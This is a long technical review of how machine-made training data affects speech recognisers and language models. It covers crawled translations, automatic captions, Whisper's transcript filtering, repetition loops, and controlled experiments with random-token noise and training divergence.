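HPLT's labels for machine-translated documents would allow a more direct test. Researchers could train one model on a random sample of a language's pages and another on the same sample with the labelled translations replaced by native pages. For a third model, they could replace the labelled translations with deliberate translations of good English pages. The difference between the first two models would measure the harm that crawled translations do, and the third would show whether better translations can make up for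 a shortage of native text.

Current evidence supports replacing crawled translations with ones made specifically for training, where a usable translation system exists, and saving good native text for the end. This order, with native text last, worked in Hindi, Gujarati, Indonesian and Tamil. It would not help much in a language like Greenlandic, where translation tools have produced unintelligible articles. In any language, native text would still have to supply the idioms and local knowledge that English pages lack.

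## Automatic captions and speech transcripts

Researchers have tested the effects of machine translation on language models in several experiments, but nobody appears to have trained two text-only models that differ only in whether their data included automatic transcripts. The evidence comes mainly from speech recognisers, whose developers noticed early on that captions from the web are unreliable training text. This evidence applies only partly to language models, because recognisers learn to match text to sound, which text-only models never receive.

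For *YODAS*, Li, Takamichi and colleagues (2024) collected 335,845 hours of Creative Commons YouTube videos with automatic captions and 86,400 hours with captions supplied by the uploader. They searched specifically for videos with captions, so these figures do not describe YouTube as a whole. The amount of automatic caption text in Common Crawl is unknown because none of the pipelines compared earlier tests for it.

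### How Whisper's developers filtered transcripts

OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio with transcripts from the internet. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports that older speech recognisers had produced many online transcripts. Earlier research had shown that mixing human and machine output in training data could significantly harm translation systems, so the researchers tried to remove the machine transcripts to keep Whisper from learning "transcript-ese", the recognisable style of such text.

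That style also helped identify the transcripts as automatic. Sound gives little indication of where a writer would put a comma, a capital letter or a paragraph break, so older recognisers left these out or added them by simple rules. Radford and colleagues considered a transcript entirely in capitals or entirely in lower case very unlikely to be human. A complete lack of commas was another cue, because a recogniser with rules for full stops might still never write a comma.

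Radford and colleagues then trained a first version of Whisper, measured its error rate on each data source, and inspected the large sources where that rate was high. Many transcripts covered only part of the speech or were poorly aligned with it. The filtering rules had also missed some low-quality machine captions, though Radford and colleagues do not report how many.

Early versions of Whisper tended to guess speakers' names, but a short period of extra training on transcripts without names fixed this. The rules for filtering out machine transcripts have become less useful, because most of them look for missing capitals or punctuation and Whisper's output includes both.

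### What each filter contributes

In *OLMoASR*, Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such filters, which Radford and colleagues had not reported. They collected three million hours of English audio with transcripts and used it to train models with Whisper's design. For the filter tests, they used the smallest model size, with 39 million parameters, and averaged the word error rate over 14 sets of short recordings.

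| Transcripts removed | Hours left | Share left | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after a check that speech and text are English | 2,010,447 | 100% | 37.2% |
| Mostly upper or lower case | 1,367,506 | 68.0% | 32.4% |
| With repeated lines | 1,207,676 | 60.1% | 22.7% |
| With repeated lines, or mostly upper case | 1,139,722 | 56.7% | 21.9% |
| With repeated lines, or mostly upper or lower case | 944,106 | 47.0% | 22.6% |
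| In disagreement with a second transcript | 908,923 | 45.2% | 20.7% |

Removing transcripts with identical consecutive lines helped three times as much as filtering by letter case. Ngo and colleagues do not break down the errors, but a model trained on repeated lines may have learned to repeat itself, which would add many wrong words to its output.

After removing the repeated lines, Ngo and colleagues found that filtering out lower-case transcripts too removed almost 200,000 hours of data and made the result slightly worse, so they kept those transcripts in their final corpus. The difference of only 0.7 points could be chance, but it suggests that a speech recogniser can learn from text in the style of a machine transcript.

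Ngo and colleagues scored their models as Whisper's developers did, standardising the text before counting errors so that harmless differences in style would not matter. A recogniser that wrote everything in lower case would probably lose nothing on such a test. The results are therefore less reassuring for language models, because people reading a language model's output would immediately notice missing capitals.

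The last filter compares the uploaded transcript with a machine transcript of the same audio. It removes a whole document if the word error rate between the two is above 50%, and a single segment if it is above 70%. The data left after this filter was the smallest training set, but it produced the best recogniser. However, the filter only tests whether the text matches the speech, so if an uploader posts automatic captions as their own, the two transcripts will be nearly the same and the filter will keep them.

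The improvement must therefore come largely from removing transcripts that were unrelated to the audio, incomplete or badly timed. These mismatches matter much less for training a language model, since an accurate transcript attached to the wrong video is still good text. The result for repeated lines is more relevant, because the repetition is in the text.

### Recognisers trained on automatic captions

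Li and colleagues compared the two kinds of caption more directly by training one English speech recogniser on 100,000 short clips with uploaders' captions and another on 100,000 with automatic captions. They had first filtered both sets to remove clips whose captions did not match the audio. The table gives errors per 100 characters.

| Type of error | Trained on uploaders' captions | Trained on automatic captions |
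|---|---|---|
| Insertions | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| Deletions | 7.5 | 26.6 |
| Substitutions | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Total | 14.9 | 32.3 |

The text of the paper gives 7.0 for deletions with uploaders' captions, but only the 7.5 in its table adds up to the total.

The second recogniser made about as many substitutions as the first but left out more than a quarter of the characters. One possible reason is that automatic captions omit words, and the recogniser learned to do the same. Another is that YouTube cuts automatic captions into pieces of at most 44 characters, often in the middle of a phrase, as in "community and you're spending your money". A recogniser trained on such pieces may write too little when it hears a longer stretch of speech.

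The comparison also favours the uploaders' captions because their clips are longer. Clips average 5.6 seconds with an uploader's caption and 3.2 seconds with an automatic one, so 100,000 clips come to roughly 156 and 89 hours. The recogniser trained on automatic captions therefore probably had little more than half as much speech to learn from. That could explain part of the gap, but it seems unlikely to cause so many deletions and no extra substitutions.

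The short pieces also cause problems in text corpora without a rule like C4's on line endings, because a pipeline that joined them into paragraphs would produce long passages without a full stop.

### Machine transcripts with a second check

Machine transcripts have improved a great deal since Whisper's developers tried to exclude them from its training data. In *ufakzeka-kulak*, Teke (2026) trained a Turkish speech recogniser on 4,977 hours of speech, using machine transcripts for 4,327 hours (87%), uploaders' subtitles for 370 and human transcripts for only 281.

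Teke took the YouTube audio from YODAS but ignored its automatic captions and transcribed everything again with a recent version of Whisper. If an uploader's subtitle differed from this transcript by no more than 20% of words, Teke used the subtitle. Otherwise, Teke used the Whisper transcript, but only if its character error rate against a transcript from another developer's recogniser was at most 10%. This check removed 1,135 hours, about a fifth of the machine transcripts.

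The check kept 74% of 3,428 clips with human transcripts and lowered Whisper's word error rate from 16.3% to 12.5%. Both error rates are overstated because the human transcripts split some words in unusual ways. The check can't detect a mistake that both recognisers make.

The finished model got 9.2% of words wrong on FLEURS, a standard test of read speech, compared with 13.4% for a version of Whisper nearly eight times its size. The largest Whisper model did better, at 6.0%. This is good evidence that accurate, checked machine transcripts can train a useful recogniser, so the YODAS captions probably did harm because of their quality and format rather than because they were machine-made.

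On the same test, Teke's model wrote 84% of the required full stops but only 36% of the commas. It may have learned from Whisper's transcripts to leave out commas, or commas may be hard to hear.

### Subtitle credits over silence

Gouvert, Hunter and colleagues (2025) observed in *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* that Whisper tends to respond to silence with lines such as "subtitles from amara.org community". This is the clearest mistake that Whisper seems to have learned from bad captions. Amara is a website where volunteers subtitle videos, and credits like this one usually appear in a video's final seconds.

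Whisper's training procedure suggests how this happened. Radford and colleagues cut each recording into 30-second segments and paired each with the matching part of the transcript. They included some segments without speech to teach Whisper to output a special marker for them. But if a subtitle credit was on screen while the closing music played, Whisper was trained to transcribe the music as that credit.

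Even if a subtitle credit is rare in the training data, a model can learn to produce it often when it mistakenly writes text for audio without speech. Suppose that out of 1,000 segments without speech, 950 have no text, 20 have the same subtitle credit, and 30 have other stray text that is different each time. A model that matched these frequencies would write the credit for only 2% of the segments. But when it failed to output the marker for no speech, it would write the credit 40% of the time, because the credit appears in 20 of the 50 segments that have text.

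The explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because OpenAI has not published Whisper's training data. Gouvert and colleagues believe the data resembles their own collection of YouTube subtitles.

Lucie's developers removed subtitle credits from the Lucie dataset, along with emojis and notes such as "[Music]", citing Whisper's tendency to produce credits when the audio is silent. Lucie-7B, the model they trained on the dataset, handles French, English and a few other languages. It can't make Whisper's mistake in the same form because it takes only text as input. Removing the credits is still sensible, since they aren't part of what anyone said. The larger risk for a language model is indirect: Whisper adds a credit to a transcript, someone publishes the transcript, and the language model learns the credit as part of the speech.

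### Caption rules for a language model

The other rules Gouvert and colleagues applied to French YouTube subtitles are similar to those used for training speech recognisers. The table shows how much was left after each step.

| Step | Videos | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Subtitles labelled as French and not marked as automatic | 52,778 | 10,654 |
| A language identifier confirms that the text is French | 51,934 | 10,425 |
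| The text has capitals, lower case and punctuation | 45,488 | 8,904 |
| A recogniser's transcript of the first 30 seconds matches well enough | 37,513 | 7,541 |
| Software can align the text with the audio | 36,618 | 6,729 |

In the third step, 12% of the videos failed a test meant to detect machine transcripts, even though YouTube had not marked any of their subtitles as automatic. Some uploaders evidently post machine output as their own subtitles, though others may just type without capitals. The uploaders' captions in YODAS probably include machine transcripts too. If so, the comparison between the two kinds of caption understates the difference between human and machine text.

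The last two steps are useful mainly for training speech recognisers, and they removed almost 9,000 videos. A language model could have learned from many of those videos' subtitles, since text with the wrong timing is still readable. The loss hardly matters here, because subtitles make up only about one in 7,000 tokens of the dataset.

### Loops and invented passages in podcasts

In *Mapping the Podcast Ecosystem with the Structured Podcast Research Corpus*, Litterer, Jurgens and Card (2024) used Whisper to transcribe more than 650,000 hours of English podcasts from May and June 2020. They chose a small version with 74 million parameters to save time. In the transcripts, they found phrases repeated many times in a row, especially where the recording had silence, music or a change of language.

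To remove these, they counted how often each four-word sequence appeared in an episode and dropped the episode if any one sequence made up more than 5% of the total. This removed about 11% of the data and left 1.1 million transcripts totaling 6.6 billion words.

The rule catches only extreme cases. If a phrase of L words repeats over and over and fills a share s of the transcript, it produces L different four-word runs, each with a share of about

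share of each run = s / L.

The episode is dropped only if s is greater than 5% of L. This means a single repeated word has to fill more than 5% of the transcript, "thanks for watching" more than 15%, and a ten-word sentence more than half. The average transcript has about 6,000 words, so a transcript of that length with 250 copies of the same ten-word sentence would stay in the corpus. More than 11% of episodes therefore probably contained loops, at least for this version of Whisper.

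Litterer and colleagues also compared more than 100 segments with the audio and found only one with invented text. Its timestamps ran past the end of the recording, which makes this kind of error easy to filter out. In the tests mentioned earlier, one version of Whisper wrote words for 40.3% of recordings without speech. The two results are compatible because most of a podcast is speech. If 2.5% of segments had no speech and Whisper invented text in 40% of those, about 1% of all segments would contain invented text.

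One case in about 100 gives a very uncertain estimate, and the true rate could be close to zero or as high as 5%. Even a low rate adds up over a long recording. Whisper processes audio in windows of up to 30 seconds, so a typical half-hour episode has at least 60. If each window had an independent 1% chance of containing invented text, 45% of episodes would contain some, and a repetition rule would miss any invented text that appeared only once.

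### Transcripts in the Common Pile

Automatic transcripts reach language models through training datasets such as the Common Pile. For this dataset, Kandpal and colleagues picked more than 2,000 YouTube channels by hand and used Whisper to transcribe over 470,000 hours of their videos. The filters they list reduced the number of transcripts from 1.13 million to about 998,000, but none of them checks specifically for repetition loops.

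Kandpal and colleagues chose channels with a lot of speech, so serious loops may be less common in their transcripts than in the podcast transcripts. They don't say which version of Whisper they used, so the 11% from the podcast corpus isn't a reliable estimate for theirs.

Kandpal and colleagues trained their first seven-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, of which the transcripts supplied 4.7 billion, or 0.47%. An hour of video yields only about 10,000 tokens, so a trillion tokens of transcripts would require about 100 million hours of video.

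Kandpal and colleagues also gave the transcripts little weight. The model trained on them once and on many other sources six times, and they were left out of the final phase, which used only sources considered high quality. It is unclear whether a test led to this decision. According to the main text, they trained separate models only on sources large enough to be repeated fewer than four times in 28 billion tokens, which would exclude the transcripts, but an appendix describes a separate model for every source. The paper gives no score for the transcripts.

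### A video model trained on captions

The closest thing to a test with and without captions involves a language model that also processes video. In *LiveCC*, Chen, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took Qwen2-VL-7B-Base, an existing model for images and text, and trained it further on about five million video clips with YouTube captions. They placed the words between the video frames in the order people said them. They describe the captions as generally low quality, without punctuation and often with garbled characters, but cheap and plentiful.

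They filtered the captions with a small language model and kept those with an average loss between 1.5 and 6.5. If the loss uses natural logarithms, this range corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.5 to 665. A very high loss often meant bad speech recognition. A very low loss suggested that the text was predictable without the video. The lower limit should also remove transcripts that repeat the same text over and over.

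Afterwards they trained the model on better transcripts from an improved version of Whisper and on questions and answers. They gave the original Qwen model the same final training without first training it on the YouTube captions.

| Test | Without YouTube captions | With YouTube captions |
|---|---|---|
| Sports commentary preferred to GPT-4o's | 33.7% | 41.5% |
| Questions about sports videos | 67.1% | 66.8% |
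| Questions about videos in general | 63.6% | 64.1% |

The captions made the model better at commentary and had almost no effect on its answers to questions, so flawed captions can apparently teach a model something useful without obvious damage to its other abilities. In a separate series of shorter runs, increasing the number of clips from five million to ten million lowered accuracy on general video questions from 61.0% to 58.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had trained too heavily on one kind of text, so the drop is weak evidence about caption errors.

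Their results also offer slight evidence that a language model can learn the style of transcripts. In a published example, the final training improved the punctuation and capitalisation of the model's commentary, which suggests that the model had earlier picked up the style of the captions. The commentary scores would not show this as a fault, because the language model that judged each commentary compared it with a transcript of the real one and took similarity of style into account.

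A text-only model would lack the video, which may help a model make sense of a bad caption. It would also train on a much smaller share of transcripts. A model trained on a broad corpus can learn that transcripts have few commas without leaving commas out elsewhere, because its predictions depend on context. Transcript style is more likely to be a problem if transcripts dominate the training data, as they could in languages with little written text.

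### Transcripts for Fongbe and Hausa

Many African languages have far more recorded speech than text online, and transcribing it is an obvious way to build a training corpus. In *From Speech to Text Corpora*, Adjovi, Olufemi and colleagues (2026) tried this for two West African languages, Fongbe (about 2.2 million speakers, mainly in Benin) and Hausa (more than 80 million).

Whisper does not support Fongbe and tends to transcribe it as French. Adjovi and colleagues therefore adapted MMS, another speech recogniser, using a small collection of transcribed speech. On a standard test of Fongbe read aloud, the adapted model had a word error rate of 9.5%, compared with 44% for a 2016 system. For Hausa, they used a version of Whisper that a Nigerian government institute had already adapted. They then transcribed 45 hours of YouTube videos and had native speakers rate 50 random segments in each language.

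| Measure | Fongbe | Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating out of 100 | 36.5 | 57.4 |
| Segments rated acceptable (60 or more) | 20% | 60% |
| Recogniser's average confidence | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| Segments with confidence above 0.7 | 81% | 65% |

The Fongbe recogniser did well on its benchmark but badly on real videos, which have noise, music and speakers who switch to French. It also often got the tone marks wrong. A wrong tone mark can turn one Fongbe word into another, so the text may look normal but mean something else. If the recogniser repeatedly makes the same tone errors in the same words, a language model could learn them as correct Fongbe.

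The difference between the languages is less certain than the ratings suggest. Adjovi and colleagues used different recognisers, kinds of video and raters for each language. Confidence scores from different recognisers are also not directly comparable.

The confidence scores are a poor filter for Fongbe. A threshold of 0.7 would keep 81% of the segments, but only about 20% of all segments were acceptable, so at most a quarter of those kept could be acceptable. Adjovi and colleagues consider the Hausa transcripts usable after modest correction. That seems optimistic, since 40% of the segments fell below their own standard and they did not test the transcripts by training a language model on them.

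Teke's method of comparing two independent recognisers might work better than confidence scores, but both recognisers must be fairly accurate on ordinary recordings. Few recognisers support Fongbe, and the one that Adjovi and colleagues adapted produced mostly unacceptable text.

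## Experiments with measured amounts of random noise

Researchers who study scans, translations or captions from the web usually can't control the errors in them. With artificial noise, they can set the amount exactly and train otherwise identical models with and without it. Two such experiments seem to contradict each other. In one, adding random tokens until they made up a fifth of the training text hardly raised a model's loss. In the other, random tokens made some training runs fail completely.

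Both measure loss in nats, as the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A loss of L nats corresponds to a perplexity of e^L, so a rise of 0.01 nats raises perplexity by about 1%.

### Random tokens in GPT-2's training text

In the first experiment in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues trained models the size of the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on OpenWebText, which contains about 8 billion tokens. To imitate garbled web pages, they added sequences of random tokens. They chose these almost evenly from the whole vocabulary but made about 100 tokens more common than the rest. The noise made up 1%, 5% or 20% of the data.

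On clean test text, 5% noise raised the loss by only 0.2% and 20% noise raised it by about 1%, and no training run collapsed. Part of the rise came from having less clean text in the same number of training steps, and the gap narrowed when the researchers compared models trained on equal amounts of clean text. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise had a lower loss than the model trained without it, which the researchers could not fully explain.

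They then froze each model and trained a small classifier on its output for four tasks, three on the sentiment of reviews and one on sorting newsgroup posts by topic. The table gives average accuracy with two kinds of classifier.

| Noise in the training text | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 71.0% |
| 1% random | 71.3% | 71.6% |
| 5% random | 71.1% | 70.9% |
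| 20% random | 71.3% | 71.3% |
| 5% Gaussian | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The random noise had no visible effect. For the Gaussian noise, the researchers drew token numbers from a bell curve, so about 95% of the noise came from some 2,000 tokens in the middle of the vocabulary list. The model trained with this noise predicted clean text better than the one trained with 5% random noise, but its accuracy with the linear classifier was 1.4 points below the clean model's. Ru and colleagues concluded that a low loss does not guarantee good results on other tasks. That is probably true in general, but their evidence is weak because the drop disappeared with the second classifier.

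Their remedy, local gradient matching, changes how the classifier is trained but does not change the language model. It adds slight random disturbances to the language model's output and penalises the classifier if these change its gradient, the direction in which training would adjust it. This raised the accuracy of the model trained with 20% noise by 0.2 points with one classifier and 0.5 with the other, while the clean model gained 0.7 points with both. The method also helped Llama 3, to which nobody had added noise, so it seems to improve classifiers in general and do little to repair noise damage in particular.

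### When noise makes training diverge

In *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026) tested larger models, with 480 million to 5.2 billion parameters, for loss divergence, a failure in which the loss rises and does not recover. They counted a run as diverged if its loss stayed more than 0.5 nats above its earlier minimum for at least 600 steps. Because divergence depends heavily on chance, they repeated each setting 20 times with different random seeds, which change the model's starting weights. On clean text, none of the 20 runs at each model size diverged.

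They added noise in two ways. Overwriting replaces each token with a noise token with probability α. Inserting keeps every original token and puts noise tokens between them. For noise to make up a share α of the finished document, a document with n clean tokens needs

noise tokens = nα / (1 − α).

A document with 900 clean tokens and α = 10% receives 900 × 0.1 / 0.9 = 100 noise tokens, for a total of 1,000. Inserting 10% of 900, or 90 tokens, would make the noise share 9.1%. At α = 55%, which the researchers used to compare types of noise, the same document would receive 1,100 noise tokens.

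Real junk often uses few distinct tokens, as in hash codes made of digits and a few letters. Zhang and colleagues therefore varied the number of distinct noise tokens from the full vocabulary of 200,000 down to five. Fewer distinct tokens caused more divergence. The choice of five tokens made almost no difference, even though the tokens in some sets each occurred about 12 million times in the clean text and those in one set never occurred. Inserting noise into the text caused more divergence than overwriting text with it.

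Larger models diverged more often, mainly because their additional layers made training much less stable. Making a ten-layer model four times as wide had a limited effect. A model with 35 layers and 2.5 billion parameters diverged in three of 20 runs (15%) with only 5% noise, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 38%. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, diverged about as often as ordinary models with the same number of active parameters.

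### Telling noise from a high learning rate

Training can also diverge because the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model, is too high. Developers need to know which problem they have to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

Zhang and colleagues found a difference in the attention logits. A model's attention layers decide how much each earlier token should influence the current one. They compare a query vector q from the current token with a key vector k from each earlier token:

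logit = (q · k) / √d,

where d is the length of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the logits into weights that add up to one. If one logit is far larger than the rest, nearly all the weight falls on a single token and training can become unstable.

The researchers recorded the largest logit after 1,000 steps. With noisy data, runs had some risk of diverging in settings where this value exceeded about 1,800. With high learning rates, the threshold was about 4,000, which the noisy runs never reached, even at noise levels where every run diverged. If a run fails, a maximum of 2,500 would therefore suggest that noisy data was the cause, while 5,000 would suggest a high learning rate. The thresholds held across the model sizes tested, but they depend on the training setup. Earlier work on high learning rates had found a threshold of 10,000 after 2,000 steps.

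A technique called QK-layernorm, which rescales the queries and keys, prevented every divergence, even at 70% noise, where all 20 runs had diverged without it. Among runs that never diverged, those with more noise still predicted clean tokens worse.

### Why the two experiments disagree

The experiments differ in most of the ways that turned out to matter:

| | Ru and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
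|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million in the main tests | 480 million to 5.2 billion |
| Noise tokens | Whole vocabulary, with about 100 made more common | Five tokens in most tests |
| Position of the noise | Sequences added to the corpus | Within clean documents |
| Share of noise | 1–20% | 5–70% |

These findings are compatible, since a small model trained with varied noise in separate sequences should be stable, while the most disruptive kind of noise can destabilise a deep model when it occurs inside documents. Depth alone is not enough to cause instability. In *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 36-layer GPT-2 on text in which random tokens from the whole vocabulary replaced 10% of the original tokens, and its loss rose only moderately.

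Zhang and colleagues also deliberately looked for the worst case. They left out QK-layernorm and used a learning rate of 0.0185. On clean text, their 540-million-parameter model started to diverge at a learning rate somewhere above 0.03. A more cautious setup might have tolerated more noise. But they stopped every run after 20,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, so they would have missed any later divergence.

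### Why an ideal predictor loses little

A short calculation explains why whole documents of noise should do little harm. If a share α of documents is noise, an ideal predictor, one that has learned the mixture perfectly, gives each document d a probability that follows the mixture formula given earlier:

Q(d) = (1 − α) · P(d under clean text) + α · P(d under noise).

The second term cannot be negative, so Q(d) is at least (1 − α) times the probability under clean text alone. Taking −ln of both sides gives

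extra loss on a clean document ≤ −ln(1 − α).

At α = 20%, the limit is −ln 0.8, or 0.22 nats, for the whole document, however long it is. For a 1,000-token document, that averages 0.0002 nats per token.

The added loss is small because the predictor can identify the type of document after a few tokens. Before the first token, the odds are four to one that the document is clean. Suppose every token has a probability of one in 50,000 in noise. If the first token has a probability of one in 1,000 in clean text, the odds rise to 200 to one. If the second has a probability of one in 20 in clean text, they rise to 500,000 to one. From then on, the predictor can treat the document as clean, so almost all the added loss comes from the first token.

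Ru and colleagues give a related explanation. They also assume that no opening sequence occurs in both clean text and noise, and they treat learning the noise as a trade. Let p_c be the model's typical probability for a clean token and p_n its typical probability for a noise token. If the model gives up ε of the first to gain ε/k of the second, the noise leaves the best model unchanged as long as

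α ≤ k · p_n / (p_c + k · p_n).

Random tokens are almost impossible to predict, so the model gains very little from fitting them compared with what it gives up, and k is large. With invented values of p_c = 0.05, p_n = 0.00002 and k = 1,000, noise would have no effect until it exceeded about 29% of the data. This argument concerns the best model that training could reach. Ru and colleagues acknowledge that it does not describe the training process, when divergence happens.

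### What the bound leaves out

Real models do not come close to the bound, because they have to learn to tell text from noise with limited parameters and computing power. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained models of 160 million parameters on C4, replacing some of the 2,048-token training sequences entirely with random tokens. The first two columns of figures below come from their results after 20,000 steps. The bound is −ln(1 − α) divided by 2,048.

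| Share of noise | Loss on clean text | Rise per token | Bound per token | Equivalent share of clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.506 | – | – | 100% |
| 10% | 3.529 | 0.023 | 0.00005 | 88% |
| 30% | 3.582 | 0.076 | 0.00017 | 65% |
| 50% | 3.656 | 0.150 | 0.00034 | 42% |

The rises in loss are more than 400 times the bound, but most of the increase comes from losing the clean text that the noise replaced. With 50% noise, a model gets only 10,000 steps' worth of clean text. A model trained on clean text alone for 10,000 steps had a loss of 3.627, so the missing text accounts for about 0.121 of the 0.150-nat rise. The noise itself accounts for the other 0.029 nats, which is about 85 times the bound.

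The last column estimates how much clean training would have produced the same loss, assuming that loss falls linearly with the logarithm of training steps. The figures are only slightly below the shares of clean text (90%, 70% and 50%), so noise in separate sequences does little harm beyond taking the place of clean text. Uncleaned OCR did far more harm. Talkie's developers found that training on it was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, even though OCR errors usually affect a minority of the words on a page.

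One likely reason is that OCR errors are scattered through the text. If each token in every document has a chance α of being noise, the probability that all n tokens are clean is (1 − α)ⁿ, and the bound becomes

extra loss on a clean document ≤ −n · ln(1 − α).

At 20% noise, that allows the loss to rise by up to 0.22 nats per token, which would raise perplexity by 25%. Because any token might be wrong, the predictor can no longer identify a noisy document at the start and treat it separately.

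The bound also allows serious harm in a single context. Suppose an article about Mrs. Thorne makes up one in 1,000 clean documents. One in 1,000 documents in the whole corpus is a bad scan of it, identical except that the name is "Thome". About half of all copies then have the wrong name, so an ideal predictor would write "Thome" half the time. In the correct article, this raises its loss at the name by 0.69 nats. But its loss on the whole article rises by only 0.001 nats, because the extra copies make the words before the name easier to predict.

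The bound does not apply if the correct version is missing from the corpus, as it may be for the old paper behind "vegetative electron microscopy", because the clean distribution the model learns does not include that version. Experiments that report only average loss cannot rule out either kind of error.

### Training on synthetic sequences first

Developers can also try to make a model more resistant to noise. Guo and colleagues added a short "pre-pre-training" stage before pretraining. For this stage, they generated artificial token sequences with 1,000 recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The networks had random weights and were never trained. The sequences look like noise, but each token depends on those before it, so there is a pattern to learn.

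For the 160-million-parameter model, this stage lasted 500 steps. Ordinary pretraining on noisy text then followed, and the loss on clean text after 10,000 steps was lower at every noise level:

| Share of noise | Ordinary pretraining | With synthetic stage | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.627 | 3.603 | 0.024 |
| 10% | 3.659 | 3.628 | 0.031 |
| 30% | 3.719 | 3.681 | 0.038 |
| 50% | 3.818 | 3.761 | 0.057 |

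After a synthetic stage of only 65 million tokens, a model with one billion parameters and 15% noise needed 49% less natural text to match ordinary pretraining. Starting with purely random tokens barely helped. Artificial sequences that matched the frequencies of single tokens, pairs and triples in the networks' output also barely helped, so the benefit seems to depend on longer patterns.

Guo and colleagues expected noise to harm a model by leading it to use random tokens to predict other random tokens. They measured how strongly the model attended from one noise token to another. At the start of pretraining, models that had gone through the synthetic stage showed more of this attention than the others. Within 2,000 steps they showed less, and the difference lasted. The synthetic stage apparently helps a model learn to ignore noise during pretraining, rather than teaching it to do so beforehand.

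In the table, the synthetic stage improved the loss by 0.024 even without noise. That is over 40% of the improvement at 50% noise, so much of that gain comes from a generally better starting point. The method also helped on naturally noisy web pages, but these were mostly directories, advertisements and repeated boilerplate. The researchers did not test it on scans, transcripts or translations.

### Junk facts and limited capacity

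An older experiment concerns perfectly readable junk. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts, such as birth dates and employers, the models stored. The models could store about two bits of information per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about one bit after 100 exposures.

In the junk experiment, one-eighth of the tokens came from biographies that counted as useful, and each useful fact appeared 100 times. The rest came from biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared at most once. The junk reduced the models' capacity for useful facts by a factor of up to 20 compared with training on the useful biographies alone. The reduction shrank to a factor of 3 when each useful fact appeared 300 times, and to a factor of 1.3 when each appeared 1,000 times.

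Junk biographies of only 1,000 people, repeated many times, did no harm, presumably because the models learned them quickly and had plenty of capacity left. A constant supply of new facts did cause harm. Random tokens are also new each time, but a model can distinguish them from useful text almost immediately, whereas it cannot distinguish a useless biography from a useful one by its form.

Allen-Zhu and Li largely solved the problem by putting a special token in front of every useful biography, which cut the loss at 100 exposures from 20-fold to twofold. They compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the start of a page. The models were not given the token's meaning but learned from the training data to prioritize memorizing the text after it.

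This may be relevant to fluent machine errors, because a mistranslated name or an invented sentence in a transcript looks like any other fact. If the errors are all different, they could take up capacity in the same way. A label for machine-translated pages, like the one HPLT supplies, might help a model separate them from the rest. But seven-eighths is an extreme share of junk, and most sentences in a translation or transcript are still useful. The experiment also provides little evidence about style or reasoning, unlike the 2025 "brain rot" experiments, in which further training on junk tweets written by people lowered models' reasoning scores.

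### Random tokens as a training aid

Some researchers add random tokens on purpose when they have little text. A model that trains on the same text many times starts to memorise it, and its loss on new text rises. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, replaced 15% of the context tokens with random ones but still trained the model to predict the correct token at every position. They tested this on ten small text collections, repeating most of them about 22 times during training.

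The loss at the end of training was lower for nine of the ten. For Korean speech transcripts from YODAS, the improvement was 0.93 nats, most of which came from limiting the damage of training for too long. At the best point of each run, where a careful developer would stop, the improvement was only 0.06 nats. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also reports lower losses with 5%, 15% and 30% random replacement, and 15% worked best.

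When there was plenty of text, the noise only did harm. On artificial data with a known best possible loss, Shin and Kim found that noise raised the loss by 0.02 to 0.05 nats when the model did not have to train on repeated text.

These results don't justify keeping bad scans in a corpus for a small language. In the experiments, the noise changed on every pass through the text, and the model was always trained to predict the correct token. A scanned page has the same errors on every pass, and the model learns to reproduce them.

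### How closely random noise resembles real errors

Uniform random tokens are a fair imitation of a page that software has decoded with the wrong character set. They are a worse match for most of the errors in scans, transcripts and translations:

| Machine error | Closest artificial noise | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| A stain read as a string of symbols | Insertions from a few distinct tokens | Filters remove many of the worst pages |
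| Misread letters, such as "lefl" | Random tokens within documents | The same misreadings recur, and the wrong word resembles the right one |
| A misheard word or wrong word sense | Plausible replacement words | The error depends on the sound or the original sentence, and it recurs |
| Speech invented during silence | Generated passages within real text | Recognisers often repeat the same stock phrases |

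The first row is the most relevant to divergence. OCR can turn a stain or an ornament into a long run of dots and dashes. This noise is inserted and uses few distinct tokens, the two properties that made noise most disruptive. To cause divergence, however, such symbols would have to make up a substantial share of a corpus, and rules on symbols and repetition should prevent that. Divergence is also easy to notice, and QK-layernorm prevented it in every test. With OCR, ASR and MT errors, divergence is probably a smaller danger than the model learning an error without any visible problem in training.

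Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing the errors in the third row. They replaced about 10% of tokens with either random tokens or plausible but wrong words that a small language model generated from the preceding text. In the sentence about Mrs. Thorne, for example, "house" might replace "bench". The plausible words were much easier to predict than the random tokens, with an average loss under a clean model of 6.6 nats, compared with 17.4 for the random tokens and 4.0 for the originals. But the two kinds of noise did similar damage overall.

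In ordinary training, a model first predicts each token and then uses it as context for the tokens that follow. Yuan and colleagues tested these two roles separately by putting wrong tokens in only one of them at a time. Plausible wrong words did less damage than random tokens when the model was trained to predict them, but more when they served as context. The same pattern appeared in models of several sizes and at a noise level of 3%. One possible explanation is that a model can learn to disregard an obviously random token, while a plausible wrong word looks like useful information.

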